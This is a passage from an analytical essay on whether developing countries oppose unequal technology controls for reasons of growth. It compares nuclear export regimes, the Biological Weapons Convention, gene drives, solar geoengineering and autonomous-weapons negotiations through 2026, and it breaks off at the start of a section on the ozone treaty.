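India made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India described the explosion as peaceful, but the main exporters of nuclear equipment concluded that a buyer's promise of peaceful use was not enough, and seven of them began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions of sale, which each government applies through its own export licences. The group is not based on a treaty, and countries outside it have no vote on its rules.

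Developing countries have long complained that such a club can use licensing to withhold what Article IV of the NPT promised them. Suppliers answer that the treaty itself forbids them to sell nuclear material or specialized equipment without inspections, and that the right in Article IV was always conditional. Both sides have a point, since the treaty justifies conditions on sales but gives no reason for exporters alone to set them.

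The group then weakened its own case. Since 1992 its members had required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, they exempted India, which could now buy reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and barring inspectors from its military plants. Countries that had signed the NPT had given up the bomb to obtain that trade. The exemption improved safety by bringing more of India's civil programme under inspection, but it also showed that a sufficiently important country could refuse to sign the treaty and later get one of its main benefits. China has since resisted letting India join the group, arguing that India has not signed the NPT.

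The hardest disputes concern enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium's fissile isotope. Most power reactors need a share of about 3 to 5 percent and bombs usually need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reaching reactor grade takes more than half the effort needed to reach weapons grade. A country can therefore exercise its right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and come fairly close to making the weapons that Article II forbids it to make.

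In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have extended the division between haves and have-nots from weapons to civil technology. The suppliers could not agree on the proposal, and in 2011 they settled on criteria such as NPT membership and compliance with inspections. The division between countries that enrich uranium and those that do not has never neatly matched the division between rich and poor. Brazil and Japan both enrich uranium, while the United Arab Emirates gave up the option in a 2009 agreement that allowed it to buy American nuclear technology.

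Iran reads Article IV of the NPT as including enrichment, which the treaty does not mention. Its critics reply that a state which breaks its inspection agreement cannot rely on the article, and the Agency's governing board has found Iran in breach of its agreement. The charge of unequal treatment is therefore weaker coming from Iran than it would be from Brazil. But Iran can point out that two nuclear-armed states bombed its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection, and that one of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty.

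### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the NPT hold a review conference about every five years. The latest, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, produced four drafts but decided not to put the last one forward because he saw no consensus.

The immediate dispute was over a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage, but Viet said that no single state had blocked consensus and that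 more than one section was in difficulty.

The draft's disarmament language was already weaker by then. The United Nations reported that the final draft no longer contained the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. It also dropped its criticism of growing arsenals and its language on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. In a press release on the last day, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the Arms Control Association blamed the intransigence of the five for the lack of new steps.

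So even a consensus would have left the treaty's old inequality in place. Hassan Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, similarly argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that the open quarrels at the earlier failed conferences, over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022, hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. The United States blocked the 2015 document, and Russia blocked the 2022 one. Developing countries as a bloc did not cause any of the three failures, although Iran was a party to the 2026 dispute.

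The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force whether or not a review conference succeeds. But before the 2026 conference, the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA judged in *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026) that the treaty's moral authority was increasingly in question. India has an interest in that conclusion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, has no such interest, and after the conference she told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their half of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs.

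### What Article X promises

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires all its parties alike to give up biological weapons, and Article III forbids them to help anyone else acquire such weapons. Under Article X, parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and those able to do so must help apply discoveries to preventing disease. All parties must carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

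The Soviet Union and its allies proposed the first version of Article X in 1971, in language close to that of the NPT, and non-aligned countries strengthened it. (The Non-Aligned Movement is a large group of mostly developing countries that began by avoiding both Cold War alliances.) Few governments objected at the time. As the movement gained influence, many of its members came to read Article X as a duty to help poorer countries develop their capacity in biology, while Western governments tended to read it as a duty not to obstruct them. The wording favours the broader reading, since "undertake to facilitate" is a promise to act, but it doesn't specify how much states must do.

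Critics direct much of their anger at the Australia Group, through which some 40 governments coordinate export licences for chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Critics ask why a country that has renounced biological weapons should still need permission from fellow members of the Biological Weapons Convention to buy a fermenter. Exporting countries reply that Article III of the convention makes each of them responsible for what it sells, and that letting an international committee rule on refused licences could weaken their controls.

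It is hard to measure how much legitimate trade these controls prevent. Exporting governments report few formal refusals, but those counts leave out orders that nervous companies decline to quote for. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela say that sanctions have kept medical and biological supplies from them. Some non-aligned diplomats, speaking anonymously, have said that export controls can help trade by giving sellers confidence in the buyer. India, once a critic of export control groups, joined one of them, the Australia Group, in 2018.

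### Who ended the verification talks

The Convention has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations about relevant laboratories, visits to them and investigations of suspected cheating. Cooperation under Article X was one of four main topics in the mandate. Non-aligned countries wanted a committee to oversee it, and some states, including China, had called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between members. In the sixth year of negotiations the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text, which most participating countries appeared to think was good enough.

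On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) he argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States could not support the text "even with changes". It also did not want the talks to continue on the same approach. The Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament research group, wrote that this effectively ended hopes of progress on the third day of a session planned to last nearly four weeks. The negotiators could not agree on a final report.

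Export controls did play a part in the dispute. Mahley, the American negotiator, called them a "lightning rod" for disagreement about the purpose of the talks in a statement published by the State Department. In July he insisted that the Convention was a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty. But the Acronym Institute noted that on this subject he criticized other delegations' demands, especially for the abolition of the Australia Group, rather than any flaw in the draft itself. His objections to verification and to the risk to business secrets would have applied even if no developing country had mentioned technology.

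Defenders of the American decision argue that the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments wanted to weaken export controls and would have withheld consent until they succeeded. They may be right, since any determined state could have held up consensus. But the United States acted before anyone could find out, so it is mostly responsible for ending the talks. The demands for technology are one reason six years of work had not produced an agreed text by then.

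Hughes also blamed both sides, but he mistakenly wrote that the United States withdrew from the Convention. It rejected only the protocol and remained a member.

### The working group in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group works by consensus under a Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, and reports to a review conference in 2027. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of a draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This agreement is provisional, and no delegation is bound by it if the report as a whole fails.

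The draft's cooperation provisions would create a trust fund and a permanent body to match requests for help with offers. The need is fairly clear, since by 2024 the Convention's existing database held 76 requests and 30 offers. India reminded delegates in August that the plan for the fund had already been weakened from compulsory contributions to voluntary ones. The United States then objected to letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into it. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

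Delegates made some progress on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had agreed, but they had not settled all of that text. The draft would refer verification of compliance to another working group open to all members. Delegates had agreed on most of the subjects it would cover, but not on whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding, about which the United States had raised questions. India wanted any verification to apply equally and without discrimination.

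Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. Developing countries took different positions. Brazil was trying to secure an agreement, India and South Africa were helping to draft compromises, and Niger was pressing for fair geographical representation on the scientific panel. Some small delegations had only one person available, so they could not follow all the parallel meetings.

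The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process might collapse without agreement. Guthrie reports that a few delegates are already wondering whether to work through another forum. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. Moving there might make it easier to agree on investigations, but developing countries could fairly conclude that others had dropped the promise of cooperation once it became inconvenient.

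### Did the unequal rules work?

Supporters of unequal rules can point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine do today. Export controls seem to have helped in some cases. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Under American pressure, South Korea dropped its order and France later backed out of the Pakistani contract. South Korea never built a bomb, and Pakistan had to make its bomb from enriched uranium, using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

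These cases suggest that controls delay a determined government and may stop a hesitant one. They do not show how much controls contributed to the overall result, because American protection also gave South Korea a reason to do without a bomb, and many countries probably never wanted one. The record on biological weapons is similar. Guthrie credits the Convention with a major part in keeping them rare, yet the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme while it was a member.

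Trager applies this history to autonomous weapons, arguing that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of powerful states, so it may be necessary to let a few states keep a technology. Those states would then have a reason to police everyone else, and security guarantees could reassure the countries that went without. Such guarantees address a government's fear of its neighbours, but they do much less for a government that objects to its lower status, because they come from the states whose privilege it resents.

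Trager also mentions that some scholars believe sharing civil nuclear technology led countries to seek weapons they would not otherwise have sought. If so, sharing more of it under Article IV would have made the NPT more equal but also increased the risk of proliferation. Disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states under Article VI would not have this problem, because it would not give other countries reactors or centrifuges.

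Developing countries reply that when the leading states don't keep their promises, they find it harder to win agreement to anything new. Frustration over Article VI helped to produce the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It also affects inspections under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up in the 1990s to give inspectors much wider access. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out accepting further restrictions of this kind until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also stayed out of the Additional Protocol, as well as the chemical weapons convention, citing Israel's absence from the NPT.

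Grievance may not fully explain either country's position. Brazil would rather keep its centrifuge designs and nuclear submarine project private, and Egypt has military reasons to watch Israel. But both have stayed in the NPT while declining to take on more obligations, as one would expect from governments that think they gave something up and did not get what they were promised in return. Until 1995, the non-nuclear states could threaten to let the treaty lapse, but they gave up that leverage in exchange for political commitments that remain largely unfulfilled. A government invited to join a new unequal agreement would therefore have good reason to ask for an expiry date, or for the leading states to carry out their side first.

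## Testing the growth explanation on gene drives, solar geoengineering and autonomous weapons

India's nuclear record is a poor test of the growth explanation because the same technology can generate electricity, deter a neighbour and raise a country's standing. Comparing several technologies is a better test, because the growth explanation predicts that developing countries will oppose bans on technologies they want and support bans on those they don't.

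African governments hoped that gene drives would reduce malaria, while few developing countries expected much from solar geoengineering or autonomous weapons. The comparison would be circular if a government's vote were the only evidence of its hopes. A country's malaria deaths give some idea of what it could gain from gene drives, as its arms industry and enemies do for autonomous weapons. Solar geoengineering has no equally good measure.

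### The gene-drive moratorium

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

Target Malaria, a research project with teams in London and several African countries, hopes to use a gene drive against *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. The drive would make females infertile, leaving too few mosquitoes to keep malaria spreading.

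In December 2016, campaigners at a Convention on Biological Diversity conference in Cancún asked for a moratorium on gene drive field trials and some laboratory research until safeguards and international rules were in place, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. Nearly every state except the United States has joined the convention. Some governments liked the idea, but the final agreement only urged caution in field tests and supported better risk assessment. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a moratorium would have stopped research into making gene drives safer, such as drives that stay within a limited area. His colleague Kevin Esvelt, who builds gene drives, also opposed the moratorium but wanted a mandatory register of experiments, which he did not get.

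The dispute resumed at the next conference, in Sharm El-Sheikh in November 2018, where campaigners focused on releases into the wild. The African Group opposed a moratorium, as did Canada, Argentina and New Zealand, according to Saez (2018), in *Gene Editing*. Bolivia actively supported one and Madagascar backed it, while the European Union and Switzerland took positions in between.

Supporters of the research based their case mainly on malaria. Target Malaria said the disease killed 438,000 people in 2015, 70 percent of them children under five. In June 2018 an expert panel of the African Union had reported that field use was many years away but that the benefits for Africa would "almost certainly be extensive." The panel also recommended moving in steps from the laboratory to full release, with monitoring throughout. It expected the leading laboratories to be bound by the Gates Foundation's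 access rules, which require products funded by the foundation to be available at reasonable cost to the communities that most need them.

Many African civil society groups disagreed with their governments. Mariam Mayet of the African Centre for Biodiversity accused African governments of forgetting the precautionary principle, and a coalition of groups said the Nigerian and South African delegates who spoke for the African Group did not represent them. Ali Tapsoba, a campaigner from Burkina Faso, feared that villagers would be used as test subjects.

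Some critics disputed the benefit of gene drives. Eva Sirinathsinghji, a biosafety researcher in London, told Saez that laboratory mosquitoes had quickly developed resistance to them. She also warned that a temporary fall in mosquito numbers could make malaria worse, because people who are no longer bitten lose their immunity. She said this had happened after insecticide campaigns in West Africa in the 1950s and 1960s. ETC Group pointed out that countries such as Sri Lanka and Paraguay had eliminated malaria with older methods. A government could therefore consider malaria a priority and still doubt that gene drives were the way to fight it.

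The conference did not adopt a moratorium. Its decision called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a scientifically sound risk assessment of each case and with measures in place to limit harm. It also called on them to seek or obtain, where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Campaigners and gene-drive researchers both welcomed the wording. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the UN Biodiversity Conference* (2018), the conference also extended the work of its expert group on synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms.

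The African Group therefore rejected a halt but accepted conditions on release. This is close to what Hughes predicted for emerging technologies in general: no support for denying them to developing countries, but some support for regulating them.

### The charge that funders shaped the African position

Mayet went further and accused the African Group of repeating the industry's position because the Gates Foundation had given millions of dollars to African governments and scientists. There is good evidence that the foundation, which was Target Malaria's main funder, also tried to influence the Convention. In December 2017 campaigners published emails showing that it had paid a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, $1.6 million for work on gene drives, which included recruiting scientists for an online discussion run by the Convention.

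The emails prove an organized effort to shape the debate, but not that it changed any African government's mind. Governments of countries where malaria kills many children would have a reason to keep the research going even without lobbying. Uganda's health ministry was one of the project's smaller funders, which suggests that at least one government wanted the technology enough to help pay for it. The foundation may have had more influence by deciding which tools got developed. African ministries chose whether to accept a gene drive that others had proposed, and they might have chosen something else if they had controlled the research budget.

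Influence of this kind can also come from experts with commercial interests. When the Convention's expert group on synthetic biology met in 2026, one member disclosed an active patent on gene-drive technology (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The secretariat judged that none of the members' interests prevented them from taking part objectively. ETC Group was concerned that gene-drive patents also covered farming, and it counted hundreds of agricultural uses in two of the main ones. A company with such a patent would gain from rules that African governments had supported in order to fight malaria.

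Malaria explains the African Group's general position better than those of individual countries. Madagascar backed the moratorium despite having a serious malaria problem, although its unique wildlife also gives it more to lose from an ecological mistake. Argentina has almost no malaria and opposed the moratorium. It is a major exporter of genetically modified crops, so it had reasons to resist a precedent against biotechnology. Argentina's position fits the growth explanation if farm exports count as the expected benefit, but Madagascar's is harder to fit.

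### Burkina Faso and the 2026 biodiversity conference

Burkina Faso has one of the world's heaviest malaria burdens and was Target Malaria's most advanced field site. In 2019 the project released several thousand genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. They did not carry a gene drive and were meant to build experience with releases. In August 2025 the project released another strain without a gene drive. Within days the authorities stopped the project's work, and on 22 August the military government suspended all its activities in the country and ordered it to destroy its samples.

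Malaria deaths in Burkina Faso had not suddenly dropped, so a change in the expected health benefit is unlikely to explain the decision. The government had come to power in a coup in 2022 and emphasized its independence from Western influence, which made a foreign-funded mosquito project an easy target. Local campaigners had also opposed the project for years. National regulators had approved the release, so the government was overruling its own institutions as well as a foreign foundation.

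In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments as well as conservation and indigenous groups, voted on a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The motion failed by one vote among the governments and state agencies. The members adopted a policy on synthetic biology that allows each use to be judged case by case. Neither vote bound any state, but the close result suggests that governments are much more divided than the African Group's 2018 position might imply.

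By 2026 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity were arguing over whether a new expert group should continue to assess synthetic biology, a milder kind of restraint. At talks in Nairobi in July and August, Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania supported a new group, while Zimbabwe, Argentina and Panama opposed it, according to Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*. Panama thought the group was a poor use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations. India, Egypt and Costa Rica called for precaution. The African Group asked for money and training to build its members' capacity, and for fair access to the technology and its benefits.

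Tanzania supports more oversight of gene drives even though it might want to use them. Malaria kills many people there, and scientists at its Ifakara Health Institute, working in a secure laboratory, have engineered mosquitoes for a possible gene drive. A government can hope to use a technology and still want outside experts to examine it, particularly if it has few regulators of its own.

Sirinathsinghji and Lim, writing for Third World Network, a campaign group sceptical of synthetic biology, describe a draft full of unresolved disagreements. In *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026), the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity instead reported "widespread consensus" on the subject after the same meeting. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, in its *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), asked governments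 to adopt and strengthen a plan for training and technology sharing, and acknowledged that gene drives against invasive species were still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

The full conference met in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). In the ten years since the Cancún meeting, the Convention has studied gene drives at length and put conditions on them, but it has never imposed a moratorium.

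### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. It could lower temperatures within a year or two and fairly cheaply, so one large country might be able to do it alone. It would leave carbon dioxide in the air and could shift rainfall. If the spraying stopped suddenly, much of the warming it had been offsetting would return within about a decade.

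Hot, poor countries suffer a lot from warming, so they might be expected to want solar geoengineering. Economists led by Anthony Harding estimated in 2020 that it would raise incomes most in such countries and narrow the income gap between nations. If governments had believed such estimates, economic growth would have been a reason for them to use the technology.

At their conference in Addis Ababa in August 2023, African environment ministers instead called for a global mechanism to govern the "non-use" of solar geoengineering. Their language echoed a campaign by academics for an agreement under which governments would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development, permit outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. Mexico had announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexican territory.

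In February 2024, at the United Nations Environment Assembly in Nairobi, Switzerland proposed a resolution to set up an expert group on the risks and possible uses of solar geoengineering. The African Group and allies including Mexico, Colombia, Fiji and Vanuatu worried that studying possible uses would legitimize the technology, and they wanted the text to endorse precaution and non-use. Negotiators reduced the proposal to compiling existing information but still could not agree, and Switzerland withdrew it.

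Accounts differ on who blocked the resolution. Some observers blamed the African Group and its allies for refusing a modest study unless it came with a commitment to non-use. Others blamed the United States and Saudi Arabia, which reportedly resisted restrictive language and an expanded role for the United Nations Environment Programme. Both governments had opposed a Swiss proposal in 2019. Delegates met behind closed doors and needed consensus, so both accounts may be true.

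The African ministers repeated their call for non-use in July 2025. The Environment Assembly adopted no resolution on solar geoengineering when it met that December, and it had no regular session in 2026. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed to a weaker limit in 2010. They asked governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small studies. The decision is not binding, but they reaffirmed it in 2024.

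Not everyone in developing countries supports the ministers' position. The Degrees Initiative, a British charity, funds scientists in Africa, Asia and Latin America to study how solar geoengineering would affect their regions, and some of these scientists argue that without such research their governments would have to rely on studies from rich countries. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, which included former presidents of Niger, Kiribati and Mexico, proposed a compromise that combined a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments with more research.

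In the 2024 negotiations, a large group of developing countries insisted on more restraint than most rich countries would accept. They expected others to control solar geoengineering and thought large emitters might use it as a reason to cut their emissions less. Since the ministers saw mostly danger in the technology, their position fits the growth explanation. But it also fits several other explanations, because nobody had offered them a large benefit to turn down.

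### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further action by a person. Developing countries have led much of the effort to regulate such weapons. In February 2023, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. West African states made a similar call in Freetown in April 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states in favour of a binding agreement. The organization is part of the campaign for a treaty, but its count is based on public statements.

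Most of the work on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. In September 2026 the African Group told an expert group there that the latest draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil made a similar statement on behalf of 47 countries, and by then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate from that draft.

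Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Brazil, Mexico and Panama then joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in formally proposing to finish a draft protocol in 2027. Within about three months, Panama opposed further expert review of synthetic biology and sponsored a treaty on autonomous weapons, which shows that a government can favour restraint on one technology and resist it on another.

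The United Nations General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India voted against, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia. In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, including India's. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the one in 2025.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, called for the Geneva talks to "advance to negotiations". 163 states voted in favour, 9 abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). India was no longer among the opponents. The text did not specify what kind of instrument the talks should produce, so some states that voted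 for it may still not want a binding one.

Indian diplomats have opposed a binding treaty as premature while states still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. They have also argued that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that greater precision might spare civilians. In 2023 India also objected that a General Assembly process would duplicate the work in Geneva. India has occasionally mentioned development, warning that new rules should not widen the technological gap between states.

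India's security is probably more important. India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, exchanged drone attacks with Pakistan in May 2025, and is trying to build its own drone industry. These circumstances would give it a reason to avoid a treaty even if autonomous weapons added nothing to its economic growth.

Some other reluctant states have similar interests. Turkey and Iran both abstained in 2023. Turkey exports armed drones to many countries, and Iran has supplied drones to Russia and to armed groups in the Middle East. Mali's vote against the resolution is harder to explain this way, because Mali buys its drones abroad. Its military government was relying on Russian fighters at the time and may have voted no to side with Russia.

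Pakistan has a substantial arms industry and is India's rival, but it called for a ban as early as 2013 and has been one of the most active delegations in Geneva. It may reason that India would win an expensive race in military AI, so a limit binding both countries would help Pakistan. The same rivalry can therefore lead two governments to take opposite positions on a treaty.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would slow growth very little in most developing countries. In 2019 the members of the weapons convention agreed that their work should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, so a factory robot or a driverless tractor would be unaffected. Civil and military uses share chips and software, but the proposals restrict the weapon and how armies use it, which makes them much easier to accept than a limit on AI in general.

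### The November 2026 review conference

The weapons convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had drafted a plan to produce a protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported it early in the week. Midway through the meeting, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The coalition's director put the number of opponents at only about a dozen, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

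The convention works by consensus, so a dozen opponents were more than enough to block the plan. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), the two governments and others had disputed all its main provisions by Thursday evening. The majority then gave up the demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates considered a text that would have them "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

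The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but did not settle whether it would be binding. In an interview reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should identify which weapons international law forbids and which it restricts. An unnamed diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) took some comfort that a protocol remained possible. Løvold was more pessimistic and concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.

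Pakistan had told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on the decision made there, and Egypt had asked beforehand for a fixed deadline. Both lost, and the states that weakened the text were leading military powers. It would have been wrong to predict that developing countries would be the holdouts at this conference.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Supporters of a nuclear ban had already shown how a majority can get around a consensus rule. They took their proposal to a United Nations conference that could decide by vote, and in July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands opposed and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state attended. Developing countries provided most of the votes, and Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Nigeria and Costa Rica were among the leaders.

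By September 2025 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties and 25 other signatories, together just over half the members of the United Nations. It forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, so a country can join and still have reactors. Some members have been directly harmed by nuclear testing, including Kiribati, which ratified the treaty in 2019. Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons there before it became independent.

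The nuclear ban required no real sacrifice from most of its parties, which had no nuclear weapons and had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Their support is good evidence that developing countries don't reject bans on principle, but it does little to show what they would do about a technology they were counting on. Voting for a treaty is also easier than joining it. Iran and Saudi Arabia, for example, voted to adopt the ban in 2017 but then did not sign it.

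### Comparing expected benefits with positions

The entries for benefit and harm in this table are judgements, based where possible on a country's circumstances as well as its diplomats' speeches.

| Technology and government | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives: African Group, 2018 | Large: fewer malaria deaths | Ecological damage, thought manageable | Against a moratorium, for conditions on release |
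| Gene drives: Madagascar, 2018 | Possibly large: fewer malaria deaths | Damage to unique wildlife | For a moratorium |
| Gene drives: Bolivia, 2018 | Small | Damage to nature and peasant farming | For a moratorium |
| Solar geoengineering: African environment ministers | Small or doubtful | Altered rainfall, foreign control, slower emission cuts | For an agreement on non-use |
| Autonomous weapons: African Group, Brazil, Mexico | Small | Civilian deaths, spread to armed groups | For a binding treaty |
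| Autonomous weapons: India | Military advantage | Falling behind rivals if restrained | Against a binding treaty so far |
| Autonomous weapons: Pakistan | Some military advantage | A stronger Indian arsenal | For a binding treaty |
| Nuclear weapons: parties to the ban | None | Fallout, famine, harm from testing | For a complete ban |

Expected benefit correctly predicts the positions of the large blocs. The African Group resisted a moratorium on gene drives, the only one of these technologies that promised its members a large benefit, and it or its ministers supported limits on solar geoengineering and autonomous weapons. But expected benefit is a poor predictor of the positions of Madagascar and Pakistan, and it doesn't explain why Burkina Faso shut down Target Malaria's work there. Four technologies are also a small sample, and because bloc members coordinate their votes, the support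 of fifty African states counts as far fewer than fifty independent observations.

A wish for equal rules would also explain most of the table, since each of these proposals would bind every state that joined in the same way. That should appeal to governments that resent the division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. But expected benefit better explains why the African Group opposed a gene-drive moratorium, which would also have bound everyone equally.

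Sovereignty explains more of the pattern than growth does. A gene-drive moratorium would have limited what African governments could do at home, while a ban on solar geoengineering would limit what richer countries could do to Africa's weather. A government that mainly wanted to control its own territory would oppose the moratorium and support the ban, whatever it thought about growth. Burkina Faso also fits this explanation, because its government gave up a possible health benefit and gained control over foreign researchers. But mosquitoes released in Burkina Faso could carry a gene drive into Ghana or Mali, so a neighbour that valued its sovereignty might want a moratorium.

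Distrust of rich countries is a less complete explanation. It helps explain the opposition to solar geoengineering, but not why African governments accepted gene-drive research that relied heavily on an American foundation. Their distrust seems to depend on who controls a technology and whether promised benefits arrive. In 2024 members of the biodiversity treaty set up the Cali Fund, which companies are supposed to pay into when they use genetic data. Two years later it was nearly empty, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Governments that helped negotiate the fund have good reason to ask for payment in advance next time.

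Lobbying can explain almost any result unless one knows which lobbyists a government listened to and why. Foundations and researchers pressed for gene drives, but campaigners also pressed for the moratorium, for the non-use of solar geoengineering and for treaties on nuclear and autonomous weapons. All these campaigns probably had some influence. Evidence that African health ministries opposed gene drives before the grants arrived would make it easier to show that money changed the African Group's mind, but Mayet's accusation includes none.

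The military-industry explanation, by contrast, clearly predicts that countries with arms industries will resist a treaty, but that prediction often fails. Turkey and India fit it, since both have growing drone industries and have held back from a treaty. Brazil and Pakistan also make and sell weapons, yet both want one. Brazil has no serious enemy on its borders, so it can accept the limits, and Pakistan might gain from limits on India. The enemies a government faces therefore seem to predict its position on autonomous weapons better than its arms industry does.

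## How the ozone treaty turned refusal into membership

In the late 1980s China and India were counting on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to help them modernize, and they refused to join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted these chemicals. They joined after richer countries agreed to pay the cost of switching to substitutes. People cite this case more than any other as proof that a side payment can overcome a refusal based on economic growth. But trade restrictions and new substitutes for CFCs came at the same time as the money, so the payment may be only part of the reason they joined.

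### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

CFCs do not burn and are not very poisonous, which made them good coolants for household refrigerators. Manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, foam, aerosol cans and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning severely over Antarctica each spring.

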